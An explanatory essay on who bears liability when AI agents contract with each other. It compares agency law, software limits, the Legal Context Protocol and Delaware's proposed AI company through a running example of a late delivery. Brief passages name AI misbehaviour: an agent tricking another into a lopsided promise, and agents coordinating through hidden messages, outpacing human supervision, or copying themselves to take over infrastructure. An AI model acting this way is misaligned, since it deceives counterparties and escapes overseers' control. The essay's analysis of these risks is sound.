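The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most US states have adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did, as the American Arbitration Association notes in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*. But lawmakers and judges had human customers in mind when they developed the rules on accepting terms. According to *Appendix E* of the Legal Context Protocol, no binding decision settles whether an AI agent accepts a service's posted terms for its owner just by using the service.

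In the best-known case, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger, treating the chatbot as part of the airline's website. W's owner could argue that R is likewise part of R's owner's business, though the passenger was a person using the airline's own site, while W is a program dealing with another program.

Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, rejects the idea that R is an agent in the legal sense. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) sets out DeMott's argument. Legal agency is a consensual relationship in which one person acts for another and under the other's control. The agent owes the other person loyalty and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. Software has no legal capacity and can't meet these conditions, however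 independently it operates. DeMott calls it "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user".

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues instead for borrowing from agency law and from the economics of principal-agent problems, in which one party acts for another that can't fully supervise it. These fields have long dealt with hidden information, limits on authority, and loyalty. But Kolt thinks they aren't enough by themselves, and calls for new legal and technical infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability.

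The two views differ in practice if R exceeded its instructions. Suppose R's owner had told R never to accept a job with less than three hours' notice, and R accepted W's at noon. If R is a tool, its owner answers for what it sent because the owner deployed it. Under agency law, R lacked actual authority, so W's owner would have to show apparent authority, meaning that R's owner had given W good reason to believe R could accept the job. A public listing that offered tables within two hours would help show this.

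DeMott accepts that apparent authority could be a useful basis for liability even though the software isn't a legal agent. Mik doubts it is needed, because a tool's user is liable anyway. Mik also doubts it would work between two AI agents, since it depends on what the other party believed about a principal and a separate agent. W's owner may have had no such belief, because nobody there read the messages.

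The tool view suits W better because W can't see R's instructions. But that view seems less fair to R's owner if W tricks R into promising 40 figures for a payment of 1. Under agency law, the promise wouldn't bind the owner, because no reasonable customer would think R had authority to make it, although the ordinary rules on mistakes in contracts might give the same result.

Agency law could also make R's owner responsible for what R knew. If R logged at 13:30 that the database was down, the owner couldn't plead ignorance. DeMott thinks this might simplify litigation. Mik is more cautious, because a model also has "knowledge" stored in its network that is hard to extract, and an owner could be held responsible for all of it.

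Some businesses have made their own rules. According to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), the retailer Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own. That protects Target, but a customer who sets a holiday budget of $3,000 hasn't approved every choice the agent makes within it.

### Leaving part of the job to software

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, take a position between these two. They use agency law to identify harms and then look for ways to avoid them in software, instead of applying rules for people directly to programs.

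They base much of their case on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. An agent that buys something usually has to go through the seller's API, and the seller decides which requests the API will carry out. R's owner could use an API to enforce the three-hour rule. If R could accept jobs only by submitting a form, the owner's server could reject any deadline before 15:00, and W would receive a refusal at noon. Desai and Riedl say such controls are arguably stronger than the discipline the law applies to human agents.

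Desai and Riedl also rely on training models to avoid harmful actions, but they find that computer scientists have no equivalent of a human agent's duties to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest. They want developers to add these duties. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a developer that sets up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. The user never sees those instructions. If W's developer had done this, W might have chosen R over a more punctual supplier, and W's owner would have a complaint against a fourth company, the developer.

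An API can prevent some bad promises. It can't settle who pays after R makes a permitted promise and delivers late.

### The Legal Context Protocol

W's owner will find it hard to bring a claim if the two sides have different records of the terms. The American Arbitration Association, which runs an arbitration service, and a company called Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 to deal with this. It has four levels, each of which adds to the one before:

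| Level | What it adds | What the parties can then show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A link to the seller's terms, at a fixed place on its website | The terms were available |
| 2 | A hash of the terms, tied to the transaction | Which version applied |
| 3 | The buyer's digital signature over the hash, with the time | The buyer's side accepted that version |
| 4 | The governing law, the method for resolving disputes, and contacts | Where and how to bring a claim |

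At level 2, W retrieves the terms before it pays, calculates their hash and compares it with the one R's owner quoted. The hash then goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If R's owner later produces a version with a 16:00 deadline, its hash won't match the recorded one.

*The Standard*, the core text of the Legal Context Protocol, requires only the link. A supplier can comply with the protocol and still leave W with no proof of what the terms were, so W should insist on at least level 2, and preferably also on the dispute terms from level 4.

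The hash also covers only the terms document. If that document is a general price list and R promised 14:00 in a separate message, W can't use the hash to prove the deadline. The parties can avoid this by generating terms for each deal, which the protocol allows. W would still need other evidence that the table arrived at 15:10.

The protocol leaves the parties to choose their own terms and remedies. It doesn't decide who pays, and the Association says it "does not make an agreement enforceable". The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* lists arbitration, escrow and reputation systems among the options, and notes that resolving a dispute after a failure can cost more than a small transaction is worth. This is probably true of W's claim over a table that cost 100, so a fixed penalty that software can collect would be more useful to W than a right to arbitration.

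A signature doesn't fully settle whether an agent had authority to sign, either. *Appendix E* suggests that an owner write a policy stating what its agent may accept. It treats signatures within that policy as authorised and leaves others to ordinary law. PYMNTS reports that the protocol halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, while the Association says the protocol never blocks a deal. Both could be right if the buyer's own policy causes the halt.

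Companies can already use the protocol for free. Google, IBM and Wayfair are among its founding contributors, and the Association says the protocol's governance is meant to pass to a neutral foundation. A May 2026 copy of the specification was labeled "v1.4-draft".

### Delaware's company for AI agents

Even a perfect record doesn't help if R's owner is a shell company with no money. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly dated 2 June, would address this by requiring money behind the agent. It would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage and which could sue and be sued in its own name. Another Delaware business would be its only owner during the trial period.

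The company is the legal person in this scheme, and the draft makes the AI manager its agent. A legislature can do this even if DeMott is right about the common law, because, as Mik notes, legal capacity comes from a legislator's decision. The draft also meets part of Rajagopalan's concern by requiring the company to give the name and contact details of a human representative of the owner to its registered agent, the firm that receives legal papers for it.

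Under the draft, the AI manager would have to document every action in a signed record. The owner would keep the business records, including everything the agent received and produced, for at least two years after the trial. State officials could inspect these records, but the public couldn't. The draft gives customers no right of their own to see them, so W's owner would probably have to ask a court.

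Before dealing with W's owner, the company would also have to tell that owner, among other things, who owns the company, when the trial ends, and that the company's owner has limited liability. Disputes would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery. W's owner would accept that court by going ahead after receiving the disclosure. If only W reads the disclosure, the earlier question arises again.

**Who would pay.** The company would pay from its own assets, and would have to keep enough of them to satisfy these conditions, among others:

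total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital

cash and near-cash ≥ minimum capital

Liabilities include contingent ones, which the company will owe only if something happens, such as losing a lawsuit. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose the minimum is 1,000 and R's company has assets of 1,500 and debts of 300. The company passes because its assets exceed 1,300, the sum of the minimum and its debts. If W's owner then claims 500 and the claim counts in full, the company needs assets of more than 1,800, so its owner has to add more than 300. A creditor could enforce the owner's duty to add the money.

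Beyond this, the other assets of R's owner would normally be safe. W's owner could reach them by showing that R's owner used the company to commit fraud or willfully break the law, or let the company do business outside its stated purpose. The draft also removes some of this protection if the company had too little capital when R broke the promise, though that may be hard for an outsider to prove months later.

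The draft avoids arguments about R's state of mind by presuming that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. It also presumes that the agent and its company know anything the agent can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". This is the broad version of imputed knowledge that worries Mik, and for a large language model it could cover much of the public internet.

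The AIC was still a proposal in late 2026. Jenkins (2026) reported in July that legislators would probably introduce the bill the following year. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, described it as a proposed law on 19 November. If it passes as drafted, each trial could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

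*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presented the plan to the public. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would run the trial. Nay heads Norm Ai, which helped develop the plan. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out this conflict of interest. In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

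### Who is able to act

Liability rules work best when they fall on someone who could have prevented the loss. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, ask who that is in three settings:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent. If a single company owned R, W and E, it could inspect R's work at 13:30 and move the deadlines itself.
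- **Federated governance:** several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. None can control the others' agents, and new failures come from conflicting incentives, such as a better offer to R's owner.
- **Open environments:** agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority, and failures can spread through whole populations of agents.

Each company has less control over the safeguards from one setting to the next. On the open internet, W's owner can still restrict what W may do or decide not to deploy it, but the owner depends on others for safeguards such as a standard way to identify agents. Reid and colleagues point out that identity standards are missing and that methods for testing groups of agents are weak. If R has no reliable identity, E's owner may not even find out which company owns R.

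Some of the risks they list are much more serious than a late table. Agents might coordinate through hidden messages, act faster than people can supervise them, or copy themselves and take over shared infrastructure. No contract between R and W would cover these risks, since the harm could fall on people who never dealt with either agent.

The report doesn't recommend policies or assign liability. It also leaves out cases where a human owner breaks the agreed rules, so it wouldn't cover R's owner deliberately taking the other client's job.

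### Tracing the lost sale

W's owner is R's customer, so its claim is the simplest. It has to prove that R promised the table by 14:00 and delivered it at 15:10, for which the commitment record and the message log are useful evidence. The rest depends on the approach:

| Approach | What W's owner would also need to prove |
|---|---|
| R is a tool | R's owner deployed R |
| Borrowed agency law | R had authority, or its owner gave W good reason to think so |
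| Limits in software | Nothing, because this approach prevents bad promises and doesn't award damages |
| Legal Context Protocol | The terms with the 14:00 deadline match the recorded hash, and W's owner has a legal claim under them |
| Delaware company | The company running R owed the table; to reach its owner, also too little capital, fraud or another exception |
| Australian report | Nothing, because it identifies who could have acted and doesn't decide who pays |

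If the contract sets a penalty of 120, W's owner collects 120. E's owner has lost 500 but probably gets nothing, because W's conditional commitment expired at 14:00, R owed the table only to W, and a contract normally gives rights only to the parties who made it. Burgess's Downstream Principle would also leave the loss with E's owner.

The result changes if W promised the report by 16:00 without any condition. E's owner must then prove that promise, the late report and the lost sale. E's owner would also normally have to show that W's owner could have foreseen such a loss when they made the contract, which would be easier if the terms had mentioned the client's deadline. If E's owner recovers the full 500, W's owner can pass on only the 120 that R's owner agreed to pay, and loses 380.

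At noon, W could ask R's owner to accept liability for the whole 500, but a company that earns 100 from the table would probably refuse. W's owner could instead charge E more for an unconditional promise and spend some of the money on a second table. If E's owner won't pay for that, it at least knows before work starts that it will bear the loss if the table is late.
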